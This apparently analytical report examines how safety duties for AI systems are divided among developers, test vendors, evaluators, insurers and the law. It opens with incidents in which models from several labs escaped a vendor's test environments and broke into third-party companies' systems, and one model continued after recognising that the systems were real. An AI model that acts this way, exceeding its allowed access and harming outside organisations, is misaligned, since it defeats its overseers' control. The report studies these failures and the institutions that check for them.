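Meta disclosed a break-in at a third-party service a week later. It blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, and Irregular replied that this was the same problem Anthropic had described, according to Moon (2026), in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*, and other press reports. OpenAI also attributed incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular about internet access. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, again because of its testing partner's misconfiguration, as Moon (2026),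 in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, reported. (The attack on Hugging Face was a separate matter, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment that was supposed to be sealed.)

Irregular ran the test environments, so it was the obvious party to secure them. But the developers wrote the instructions for their models and could read the records of what the models did. Anthropic lists several precautions that might have prevented the incidents, including checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the tests. It says both companies could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. Any one of these precautions might have been enough, so this was close to a best-shot problem, and each company could leave the work to the other.

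The developers were Irregular's customers, but the harmed organisations had no contract with Irregular or the developers. The price the developers paid for testing didn't include the risk to those organisations.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious records, and later paused some of its training. It promised more continuous monitoring, better investigation tools and stricter checks on its vendors, and said it would handle the repairs as if it alone were responsible. Irregular said it was strengthening the security of its tests and would publish a paper on how to run them safely. Meta promised more information once it finished investigating.

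Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the incidents were mostly a problem of managing a supplier, not of four developers losing control of four models. That seems right about how the incidents began but less convincing about how far they went, because the models reacted differently. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that the system was real, while a newer research model stopped on realising this. Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases, but the developer could evidently also have limited the damage through its own training.

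### A check whose quality the buyer can't see

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until Anthropic went through 141,006 test runs in July. Only six of them led to a break-in. If Anthropic had read a random sample of 1,000 runs, it would have had about a 4 percent chance of finding at least one of the six. It would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95 percent chance.

The internet connection would have been much easier to find than its rare consequences, because someone could have tried to reach an outside website from a test machine before the test began. A buyer may therefore learn more by asking for proof of a few specific precautions than by sampling a provider's output.

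Careful providers struggle to charge more than careless ones when buyers can't tell them apart. Suppose a careful test costs $300,000 to run and a careless one $200,000. A buyer might then offer $250,000 for either. The careful provider would lose money at this price, so it would have to cut corners or leave the market.

A buyer who relied on reputation, the usual remedy, could well have chosen Irregular, with its famous clients and funding from leading investors. The episode also doesn't show that Irregular was more careless than its competitors, since a provider's clean record may only mean that nobody has searched its logs.

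### When the checked company pays

A provider that depends on a developer for income has a reason not to upset that developer. In another invented example, an evaluator expects to earn $3 million over the rest of a contract. A damning report lowers the chance of keeping the contract from 90 to 60 percent, an expected loss of $900,000. If the evaluator softens the report, there is a 5 percent chance that the truth comes out and costs it $10 million in other business, so the expected loss is only $500,000. If someone other than the developer hired and paid the evaluator, the only expected loss would be the $500,000 from softening the report.

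In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, would evaluate Anthropic from the inside. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will pay for this, although the company says in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Spread evenly, Anthropic's part would be $200 million a year, or about 0.6 percent of its revenue at the rate of the first half of 2026. Cost is therefore unlikely to be what prevents a pooled fund.

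An evaluator can depend on a developer without being paid by it. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is taking no payment for assessing OpenAI's alignment tests, but it explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that OpenAI covers the computing costs, approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. The two also plan a broader assessment in 2027, whose details are still open. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has some of the same reasons to soften its criticism as one that wants to be paid.

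A provider may also have other business at stake. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is one of OpenAI's four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned the offer down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work, since OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for it.

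### What incident records are worth together

Warning signs are easier to recognise when someone can see many companies' records. Suppose a warning sign appears on average once in 10,000 test runs, and four developers each do 5,000 runs. Each developer has a 39 percent chance of seeing the sign at least once, while someone with all four sets of records has an 86 percent chance.

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack on July 21, 2026 helped other companies find their own problems. It prompted Anthropic to begin its review two days later, and on July 27 Anthropic told Irregular what it had found. According to Constantin, Irregular told the developers concerned in late July. Irregular therefore appears to have learned about the fault in its own tests from Anthropic, a customer that was responding to another customer's accident.

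Irregular was also in the best position to pool the information because it worked for all four developers. If it had noticed the open connection once, it could have protected them all. Sharing one provider also let a single fault reach all four developers. Using more providers would make such a shared failure less likely, but each provider would see fewer records.

Disclosing an incident, like publishing findings about flaws, helps competitors for free, and it also brings bad publicity. Developers were accordingly slow to disclose. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm Gemini's break-ins, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. He counts about 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October,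 and estimates that the true number is over 80. In a lawsuit, California's attorney general puts the number at 80 for OpenAI alone, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Outsiders can't tell which count is closer because there is no common record or definition of incidents.

Some organisations already share what they know. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents, which has an entry on Anthropic's test incidents. The monitor helps people compare cases, but it can include only public ones. CAISI, a US government AI testing institute at NIST, searched its old test records for models that had cheated and published examples to help other evaluators design better tests.

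Taxpayers pay for CAISI's work, and Meta pays for its free filters. Transluce, which also builds open tools, is a nonprofit. A company that sells evaluations would have more trouble justifying giving tools away. Meta may benefit from doing so because it also gives away models, and builders may be more willing to use them if they can get a free filter too.

### When a second checker relaxes the first

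After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many people wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could increase the risks they were meant to reduce. He gave three reasons. Guards may share a weakness, so one failure defeats them all (*common-mode error*). Each may do less because the others are there (*social shirking*). People who feel better protected may take more risks (*overcompensation*).

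All three can happen with AI products. Monitors built on the same model can have the same blind spots, and doctors who trust a monitor can shirk. A clinic that trusts its monitor to stop mistakes may overcompensate by letting the assistant order tests directly. The test incidents also involved some overcompensation. Anthropic ran its models without the filters that protect its public products because it wanted to measure what the models could do and believed the environment would contain them.

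Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, turned the argument about shirking into a mathematical model. Several people independently check a system for errors. Let q be the chance that there is an error, aᵢ the chance that checker i would miss it, and B the penalty that every checker suffers if all of them miss it. Checking more carefully costs c(aᵢ), which rises as the chance of missing an error falls. With n checkers, each one tries to minimise

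q · a₁ · a₂ · … · aₙ · B + c(aᵢ)

The more checkers there are, the less likely it is that any one of them will make the difference. Each therefore takes less care. If they all choose the same miss rate a, each stops when a further small reduction would cost as much as it saved:

q · a^(n−1) · B = −c′(a)

Here −c′(a) is the cost of reducing the miss rate slightly further. Whether an extra checker makes the system safer depends on how quickly this cost rises as the miss rate falls. Cheng measures this with an *elasticity*, which is 1 if halving the miss rate doubles the cost of the next small reduction and 2 if it quadruples that cost.

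The table applies Cheng's formula to three invented cost curves. In each case, a single checker would miss 16 percent of errors.

| Elasticity | One checker misses | With two, each misses | Both miss | With three, all miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 29% | 9% | 6% |
| 1 | 16% | 40% | 16% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 54% | 29% | 33% |

If two checkers both stayed as careful as the single one, together they would miss only 2.6 percent. Shirking cancels a good part of this improvement in the first row and all of it in the second. In the third row, it makes the system less safe than it was with one checker. Checkers relax much more when costs rise slowly than when they rise steeply. With steep costs, relaxing a little captures most of the possible savings, so relaxing further isn't worth it.

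However, the third row assumes that both checkers stay equally careful, the only case that Cheng considers. With an elasticity of 0.5, if one checker's miss rate falls by 1 percent, the other's rises by about 2 percent, which gives the first reason to be even more careful. This continues until one does all the checking and the other does none, and the system misses 16 percent of errors, as it did with one checker. The second checker then wastes money but does no harm, unless something forces the two to share the work equally.

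Dividing the blame is more dangerous. Cheng assumes that every checker bears the full penalty, however many there are. If two checkers with an elasticity of 1 each bear only half of it, together they miss 32 percent of errors, twice as many as one checker who bears it all, however they divide the work. A clinic that could blame the monitor for half of every bad note might be worse off than one without a monitor.

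These results are theoretical, and other theoretical work supports Sagan only in part. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three reasons, including common-mode error. The test incidents are also inconclusive. Anthropic and Irregular may each have relaxed because of the other, or they may just have misunderstood who had closed the connection. To tell which, we would need to know what each would have checked if it had been working alone.

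### Evaluators who work inside the developer

After the incidents, developers promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. These *embedded evaluators* can watch a model during training and question staff, so they should be harder to mislead than evaluators who receive only a finished model. The first agreements differ in how much evaluators may see and publish.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
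|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and records | A few models and selected alignment tests |
| What the developer can keep out of the report | Narrowly defined details | Confidential information | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models |

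METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, has the strongest terms. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly question anything the company removes, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR still has no access to customer data or the design of the models. SecureBio, another nonprofit that reviews Anthropic's work, needs the company's approval to publish.

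Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo describes its right to explain such limits as essential. That right is useful because readers who know what an evaluator couldn't examine won't mistake its silence for approval. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's promise to match Anthropic and give evaluators the same access as an employee.

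The developers gave up some of this control reluctantly. As recently as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators published, according to unnamed people in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic disputes that this describes all its negotiations, and OpenAI says it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. The companies understandably worried that an evaluator might carry one developer's secrets to a rival. One proposal was to stop evaluators from working inside two developers at the same time, but this would also stop them from noticing that two developers had the same problem, which is a large part of an outside evaluator's value.

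In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, points out that six people can't read everything a large developer produces. He contrasts the team with the groups of examiners who work permanently inside large banks. METR might have asked who was checking Irregular's test environments, or it might have spent its time on something else. A developer's own staff may also relax once the evaluators arrive. Anthropic rightly says that it remains responsible for the safety of its models, but Cheng's checkers relaxed even though they faced the full penalty.

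### Registers and public institutes

With embedded evaluation, the developer still chooses its evaluator. A public register of approved auditors could set a minimum standard of skill and independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) proposes some suitable criteria, such as knowing how tests of advanced models can mislead and owning no shares in the company being evaluated. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard for the conditions under which evaluators work, and Transluce will use it to report the restrictions it faced at OpenAI.

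A register would help a buyer like the clinic, which can't judge an auditor itself. It would do less about an auditor's fear of losing a customer, because a developer that can hire and pay anyone on the list can still pick the most lenient. In the earlier example, an honest report stopped costing the evaluator money only when someone other than the developer hired and paid the evaluator. A register would therefore work better if its administrator assigned the auditors and paid them from a fund that all developers contributed to. The administrator would also have to inspect the auditors' work from time to time, since Irregular might well have qualified for a list based on skill.

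Public institutes such as CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute avoid the problem of payment and can share what they learn for free. But they often need developers' cooperation and can't make developers accept their conclusions. When the British institute found that models had attempted cyberattacks in its tests, Anthropic replied that the tests didn't represent its production models, and OpenAI replied that the tests didn't reflect normal use, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Meta says AI hacked another company's systems during testing*. A government can also cut an institute's budget or change what it works on.

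In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance for developers and evaluators. It recommends that they test their monitors, coordinate with anyone an incident affects, notify the government and share information publicly. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance also covers the use of independent auditors and defines both incidents and near-misses. Near-misses are probably more common than break-ins, so reporting them would make a shared record useful sooner. However, a company loses little by keeping a near-miss to itself unless a law requires a report.

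The TechRadar article objects that the guidance addresses developers and evaluators but not the organisations their models might break into. Its author has an interest in making this objection, because his company sells security services to such organisations. But the organisations Anthropic contacted hadn't noticed the intrusions and learned of them only because Anthropic had checked its own records. An outside organisation can keep logs and look for unusual activity, but it then has to pay for protection against tests that other companies chose to run.

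## How contracts and insurance divide the cost

The organisations that Irregular's tests harmed had no contract with anyone involved, but the companies behind a single AI product have contracts with one another. They can therefore agree in advance who does the safety work and who pays if it fails. Under the standard terms, developers leave most of the safety work and most of the cost of failure to their customers.

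### What the standard terms require

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover businesses that build on Claude. OpenAI has a similar agreement and adds rules for particular products in its *Service terms* (2026). In the table below, an *indemnity* is a promise to pay for legal claims that outsiders bring against the other company, and a *cap* is the most that one company can owe the other. The OpenAI column follows the May 2025 version of its services agreement. A newer version took effect in January 2026 and has the same cap, according to a machine-written summary from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in online terms.

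| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Customer judges whether outputs suit its use and where a person should review them | Customer alone judges whether outputs are accurate and suitable |
| Monitoring | Customer answers for all activity under its account | Same, including activity by its own users |
| Barred uses | Anything against the usage policy; training rival models | Anything illegal or against OpenAI's policies; bypassing safety measures; training most rival models |
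| Warranty | None for outputs | The service matches its documentation, but outputs may be wrong |
| Developer's indemnity | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Customer's indemnity | Claims about its data or prohibited use | Claims about its data, prohibited use or its own application |
| Cap | Fees for the previous 12 months | Same, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |

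Suppose a patient sued OpenAI over a blood test that the clinic's assistant had invented. Under the May 2025 agreement, the software company would have to pay for the claim, because the claim concerned its own application. The agreement's liability cap doesn't apply to indemnities, so the company could owe OpenAI any amount. If the software company sued OpenAI over the same faulty output, it could normally recover no more than a year's fees.

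Both developers accept unlimited liability for one kind of claim. If a newspaper sues the software company because the model reproduced an article, the developer pays, regardless of how much the company paid in fees. It makes sense for the developer to bear this cost, because it chose the training data and its customers can't inspect it. Customers can't inspect the developer's safety training either, yet neither developer offers a similar indemnity for injuries.

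The copyright indemnity also gives customers a reason to be careful. OpenAI won't pay if the customer disabled or ignored the relevant filters or safety features. Google has a similar exception, which appears in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*.

Some terms warn customers away from the uses where mistakes do the most harm. OpenAI's services aren't meant for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and users of ChatGPT for Healthcare must verify its information and use their own professional judgement. A clause that ConductAtlas' *Provision record* dates to September 30, 2026 requires people who use OpenAI's agents to set limits and review what the agents do. ConductAtlas also reports that Google Cloud extended its ban on high-risk activities to AI agents in October. A ban can prevent harm if the developer enforces it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI can suspend customers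 who break their rules. But even an unenforced ban protects the developer, because a customer who ignores it has broken the contract.

These terms still apply when a customer buys a model through a cloud company. *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, published by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, attaches Anthropic's terms to Claude. Under its own agreement, AWS also holds customers responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, whether or not they authorised it, unless AWS caused it by breaking the agreement. In August 2026, AWS began indemnifying the output of three more services, including two agents, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). When AWS's consultants help a customer build an AI system for free, the customer is still solely responsible for testing it, according to another ConductAtlas summary.

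Companies that build products on these models in turn pass the work of checking outputs to their customers. IPsoft, which sells AI software to businesses, states that it has not tested or verified the outputs of its AI features, and tells customers to review all of them. Its indemnity also excludes copyright claims over outputs. A clinic buying on terms like these would have less protection than the software company gets from the developer. Other sellers offer more protection. For example, Linear (2026), whose project-management software includes AI coding sessions, now covers claims that its service infringes intellectual property.

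### Who does what in the shared responsibility tables

Cloud companies publish tables that divide security work between themselves and their customers. In ordinary cloud computing, the provider protects the buildings and machines, and the customer protects its data and passwords. Microsoft extends this to AI with three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application built around it, and the way people use it. A clinic that buys a finished assistant leaves most of the platform and application work to the seller. If it builds its own assistant on a rented model, it takes on the application work. In both cases, Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* makes the clinic responsible for setting rules for its staff and overseeing what they do.

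Microsoft recommends starting with finished products because they require the least expertise from the customer. That is sensible advice for a small clinic, though Microsoft sells such products.

The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), divides these duties in more detail. It distinguishes the party *responsible* for a task from the party *accountable* for it. In ordinary management usage, the responsible party does the work and the accountable party answers for the result. The deployer is responsible for both content filters and safety systems in the application, but the model developer is accountable for the filters and the scaffolding builder is accountable for the safety systems. The deployer is accountable for finding AI tools that its staff use without permission.

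CoSAI says each activity should have exactly one accountable party, since otherwise everyone blames someone else after an accident. It doesn't fully follow this principle. For the most autonomous agents, the application's builder and the supplier of the agent platform share accountability for what the agent does. CoSAI also names a party for most of the duties it lists for agents, but not for adversarial testing, in which people deliberately attack the system to find its flaws. Each company might hope that another has done this testing on the assembled product.

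The same gap can arise with third-party apps. OpenAI may review those that connect to ChatGPT but has no obligation to, and it tells users to enable only apps they know and trust. If the clinic connects an app that orders blood tests, it may be relying on a review that nobody has done.

These tables also have no legal force of their own. A developer can be accountable for its filters under CoSAI's framework and still sell them with no warranty. CoSAI advises deployers of the most autonomous agents to demand contract terms that hold the supplier accountable, but OpenAI's standard terms for agents do the opposite. AWS had not published a shared responsibility table for AI by May 2026, according to CoSAI.

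### What a cap does to a safety measure

Suppose an accident would cost the software company $1,000,000, and its contract caps the developer's liability at a year's fees of $50,000. The developer could spend $80,000 to lower the chance of the accident from 20 to 10 percent. This would reduce the expected loss by $100,000, so the two companies together would gain $20,000. But the developer's expected liability would fall by at most $5,000 (10 percent of $50,000), leaving it at least $75,000 worse off. It might save nothing, because without a warranty the software company may have no claim.

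The cap matters less when one measure protects many customers. With 17 customers in the same position, the developer would save up to $85,000, so it would have reason to pay for the measure on its own. Caps therefore most discourage work that helps only a few customers, such as testing the model on medical notes. They also discourage expensive work that helps every customer. A measure that did the same for 20 customers would be worth $2,000,000 to them and the developer together, but the developer would spend no more than $100,000 on it to reduce its own liability.

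The simplest remedy is for the software company to pay the developer for the measure. The measure saves the company $95,000, and the developer needs only $75,000, so any payment in between leaves both better off. If they agree on the payment beforehand, they also avoid the hold-up problem in Tsoy's game.

A buyer cannot easily tell whether the developer has done the work. A year without an accident is weak evidence, since it has an 80 percent chance of happening without the measure and a 90 percent chance with it. A buyer who initially saw a 50 percent chance that the developer had kept its promise would raise that to only 53 percent after such a year. A buyer who expects to learn so little may refuse to pay, even though the measure is worth buying.

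A warranty can help if someone can check the measure directly. The developer would promise that it had done the work and agree to a penalty if it hadn't. If an audit had a 50% chance of catching a broken promise, the penalty would have to exceed $150,000 to outweigh the $75,000 the developer gains by doing nothing. That is three times the cap, so the companies would have to exempt the penalty from it, as they already do for copyright claims.

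Raising the cap avoids the need to check, because the developer then loses money whenever there is an accident. The cap would have to exceed $800,000, or 16 times the annual fees, for the measure to pay for itself. The developer would charge more for taking on this risk, and the software company would have less reason to be careful.

Suppose the software company spends $30,000 a year reviewing the assistant's drafts, and stopping would raise the chance of an accident by 10 percentage points. The table shows what each company would do under different contracts.

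| Developer's liability | Developer takes measure | Software company reviews | Chance of accident | Cost of care plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $50,000 | No | Yes | 20% | $230,000 |
| Up to $750,000 | No | No | 30% | $300,000 |
| Up to $850,000 | Yes | No | 20% | $280,000 |
| Whole loss, but only if the software company reviewed | Yes | Yes | 10% | $210,000 |

With a cap of $750,000, neither company bears enough of the loss to take care. With a cap of $850,000, the developer takes the measure but the software company stops its reviews, so the product is no safer than under the low cap and the companies spend $50,000 more on care. No cap gets both to act, because the developer needs to bear more than $800,000 of the loss and the software company more than $300,000. This is Holmström's problem of dividing the proceeds, applied to a loss.

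The last contract works because the software company bears the whole loss if it skips its reviews. It resembles OpenAI's copyright indemnity, which OpenAI withdraws from customers who turn off the filters. Logs can show whether the software company reviewed its drafts, which is easier to establish than the quality of the developer's training. But after every accident, the developer would have a reason to argue that the reviews weren't good enough. Under both Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms, such disputes go to arbitration, which is usually private, so other customers would learn little from them.

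### How insurance can reward care or weaken it

The software company could instead insure the $950,000 that it can't recover from the developer. Before the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium is $190,000 if the company reviews its drafts and $285,000 if it doesn't. An insurer that can check the reviews can offer the $95,000 difference as a discount, which is more than three times what the reviews cost.

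If the insurer can't check whether reviews are happening, a fully insured company saves $30,000 by stopping them, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. The insurer expects this and charges $285,000, so the company pays more for its cover than it saves. The usual remedy is a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer still pays. Here the deductible would have to exceed $300,000 to make the reviews worthwhile again, which may be more than a small software company can afford.

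Insurance could also reward the developer's safety work. If the insurer could confirm that the developer had taken the $80,000 measure, it could cut the software company's premium by $95,000, and the software company could use some of the savings to pay for a safer model. An insurer with hundreds of clients using the same model could spread the cost of checking over all of them. Unlike an evaluator that the developer pays, it would lose its own money if its checks were too lenient. It would have more difficulty recovering money from the developer after an accident, because an insurer generally takes over only its client's rights, which are subject to the $50,000 cap.

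Some insurers would rather avoid the risk. Verisk, which writes standard wording for US insurers, issued optional exclusions for general liability policies, effective January 2026. An insurer that adds the broadest of them doesn't pay for injury or damage arising from generative AI. The US insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion, which applies to any use of AI, for policies such as directors' liability insurance.

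Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re, a large German insurer, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla introduced a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for legal claims that arise when an AI tool performs worse than expected. If an assistant has always invented one blood test per thousand notes, the policy might not cover claims over those errors, because the assistant hasn't become any worse. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. This arrangement is the most likely to reward care, provided the audits find the flaws that later cause claims.

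Exclusions can make a company more careful by leaving it with the loss, but only if it has enough money to cover that loss. A software company with $200,000 in assets can lose no more than that on a $1,000,000 claim, so reducing the chance of an accident by 10 percentage points is worth at most $20,000 to it. It would skip reviews that achieve this reduction but cost $30,000. Compulsory insurance from a well-informed insurer could therefore lead to more care than no insurance.

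AI poses a particular risk to insurers because so many products share the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1,000,000 loss in a year. If the accidents are independent, it can expect about ten claims, and more than 20 would be very unusual. If a single flaw in one model causes all the accidents, there is a 1 percent chance of 1,000 claims at once, totaling $1 billion. The expected cost is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve and will charge for that. It also has little claims history for estimating how likely the shared flaw is. Insurers can therefore more easily reward efforts to prevent frequent errors, such as invented blood tests, than efforts to prevent a rare failure that affects every customer of one developer.

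### People outside the contract

The clinic's patients haven't agreed to any of these caps, so a contract between companies can't reduce what a patient may claim from them, but it can determine which company ultimately pays. The indemnity that customers give OpenAI for their applications would pass the cost of a patient's claim back to the software company. If the software company went bankrupt, the indemnity would be worth little and OpenAI might have to pay. This gives developers a reason to insist that their customers carry insurance, even when the developers exclude injuries from the indemnities they give customers.

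Contracts do less to protect patients who never make a claim. Suppose $600,000 of the $1,000,000 loss falls on patients who don't know that software caused their injuries, or can't afford to sue. The developer's $80,000 measure still prevents $100,000 of expected harm, but it saves the companies and their insurers only $40,000 in total. Even if the companies could verify each other's work perfectly and bargain without difficulty, they would agree to leave the measure out.

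## How liability rules and statutes divide the duty

Patients can sue, and a legislature can impose duties that no contract can waive. The law can therefore make companies account for harm that their contracts leave out. Whether the company best placed to prevent that harm does so depends on which legal rule applies and to which layer.

### What each liability rule does to effort

Under *strict liability*, a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Under *negligence*, it pays only if it took less than *due care*, the level of care the law requires. Economists compare these rules by how much care each one leads the parties to take.

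When reliability depends on the parties' total effort, Varian would fine the party that can reduce failures at the lowest cost, and set the fine equal to the loss a failure causes the others. In the earlier example, a working system is worth 10 to the developer and 5 to the deployer, so a fine of 5 makes the developer act as if it had 15 at stake. If both parties choose their effort at the same time, the fine leads the developer to raise its effort from 2.30 units to the optimal 2.71, and reliability rises from 90 to 93 percent.

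Lawyers call the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost the *least-cost avoider*. Making another party liable can raise spending on care and still leave the system less reliable. Suppose a unit of care costs the deployer half as much as it costs the developer. If the deployer has to compensate the developer for failures, the deployer supplies 3.40 units at a cost of 1.70, and the system works 97 percent of the time. If the developer has to compensate the deployer instead, the developer supplies 2.71 units at a cost of 2.71, and the system works 93 percent of the time.

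Who receives the money can also matter. Suppose again that care costs both parties the same, but the developer moves first. If the developer must pay the state a fine of 5 after a failure, it can still do nothing and rely on the deployer to protect the deployer's own stake. The developer's payoff is then 7, compared with 6.29 if it supplies the care itself, so reliability stays at 80 percent. If the 5 goes to the deployer instead, the deployer loses nothing from a failure and does nothing to prevent one, so the developer has to supply the 2.71 units of care itself. A fine paid to the state would have to be about 10, twice the deployer's loss, before the developer supplied the care.

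When reliability depends on the weakest link, the same compensation reduces it to zero. The deployer again has no reason to act, but now the developer can't make up for it, because only the smaller effort counts.

Varian therefore recommends negligence for this case. Suppose a court sets due care at 2.01 units for both parties, which is the joint optimum, and anyone who falls short must compensate the other for a failure. If the deployer meets the standard and the developer doesn't, the developer's payoff is

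P(x₁) · v₁ − (1 − P(x₁)) · v₂ − c₁ · x₁

(The online copy of the paper adds the middle term instead of subtracting it, but the conclusions follow from the correct version.) The deployer faces the same choice. If it meets the standard, its payoff is 2.32. If it stops at 1.61, the level it would choose without liability, it owes the developer 10 whenever the system fails, and its payoff drops to 0.39. So both parties supply 2.01.

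Varian notes that less safe equilibria also exist, and suggests that the legal standard would lead the parties towards the best one. In this example, the less safe equilibria disappear if a careless party must pay even when the other party was careless too. If neither party did anything, the developer would owe 5 and could avoid that by spending 2.01.

Negligence also produces the best level of care under total effort, and Varian says the argument works for any other way of combining efforts. But the court has to know what that level is. Setting due care at 1.5 units in the example would add nothing, because the parties can already reach 1.61 without it. At 2.01 units the system still fails 13 percent of the time, and because nobody has been careless, a patient harmed by the failure gets no compensation.

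Courts usually limit negligence to harm that the defendant could have foreseen. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's view that many and perhaps most AI errors are unforeseeable unless people can see how the system works. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) answer in *Law at the Speed of AI* that the defendant need only have been able to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it came about, so an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. This seems right for invented blood tests, since Ontario found errors in every product it tested, but it is less clear for a failure that nobody has seen before.

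### When a defendant can't pay

Suppose a patient wins $1,000,000, and the court finds the developer and the software company equally to blame. The software company has only $200,000. If each company owes only half, the patient collects $700,000. Under *joint and several liability*, the patient can demand the whole sum from either company, so the developer pays the $800,000 that the software company can't.

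This protects the patient, but it doesn't make the software company more careful, because the company still can't lose more than it owns.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) discusses earlier work by Hay and Spier on products whose users injure other people. If the users can pay for all the harm and everyone can see how much the manufacturer has invested in safety, the best rule is to make only the users liable. If the users can't pay, it may help to charge the manufacturer for the shortfall. In the example, this would make the developer liable for $800,000, so lowering the chance of the accident by ten percentage points would be worth $80,000 to it. The same reduction would be worth nothing to the developer if only the software company were liable.

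### A model of the user who checks the AI

In a working paper published by the University of Barcelona, De Chiara and colleagues ask whether the developer or the user of an AI should be liable when the user can't see how much the developer has invested in accuracy. They call the user the operator, which corresponds to the deployer in this report. The operator might be, for example, a doctor deciding whether to go ahead with a risky treatment.

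The treatment is worth V to the doctor if it goes ahead, but with probability q it is the wrong choice and causes harm H to someone else. The doctor then also suffers a loss of reputation, d, that nobody can compensate. The AI recommends for or against the treatment. It is reliable with probability p, in which case its advice is correct. Otherwise it hallucinates, and its advice is no better than a coin toss. The doctor can pay k to check the advice, which exposes a hallucination with probability m.

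The developer starts from a baseline accuracy that everyone knows, and can privately spend more to improve it. If the doctor follows favourable advice without checking, the chance of harm is q(1 − p)/2. A liable developer therefore improves the AI until raising p further would cost more than it saves, which is qH/2 per unit of p. If the doctor checks, the saving is only (1 − m)qH/2, because checking prevents most of the harm anyway.

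In one illustration, De Chiara and colleagues set V at 4, H at 20, d at 4, q at 30 percent, m at 80 percent and k at 0.2. The table applies their formulas to these numbers. The combined gain is what the doctor and developer have left after paying for care and compensating anyone harmed.

| Baseline accuracy | Who is liable | Accuracy after investment | Doctor checks | Chance of harm | Combined gain |
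|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Doctor | 50% | Yes | 1.5% | 1.12 |
| 50% | Developer | 63% | No | 5.5% | 0.99 |
| 80% | Doctor | 80% | Yes | 0.6% | 2.04 |
| 80% | Developer | 89% | No | 1.6% | 2.19 |
| 90% | Doctor | 90% | No | 1.5% | 2.36 |
| 90% | Developer | 98% | No | 0.3% | 2.60 |

If the doctor is liable, they check whenever checking is worthwhile, which here means when accuracy is between 14 and 89 percent. But the developer invests nothing, because it can't charge more for an improvement the doctor can't see. If the developer is liable instead, it does invest, but the doctor stops checking. With these numbers, doctor liability is better until baseline accuracy reaches about 65 percent, after which developer liability is better. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the law may need to change as the technology improves.

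The middle rows are less reassuring. At 80 percent, developer liability gives the larger combined gain even though it makes harm almost three times as likely. Checking takes effort and sometimes makes the doctor abandon a treatment that would have worked, and the benefit of avoiding both outweighs the extra harm. This is reasonable only if money fully makes up for the injury, as the model assumes. Someone who doubted that assumption would want to keep the doctor liable for longer.

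In the rows where the doctor is liable, the doctor stops checking as the baseline rises from 80 to 90 percent, and the chance of harm more than doubles. The combined gain still increases, but an outsider who cared only about injuries would prefer the worse AI.

The trade-off disappears if the doctor can observe the AI's accuracy. The doctor then pays more for a better model, and making the doctor liable leads to both the right investment and the right amount of checking. Trustworthy test results could therefore improve a liability rule without changing who is liable.

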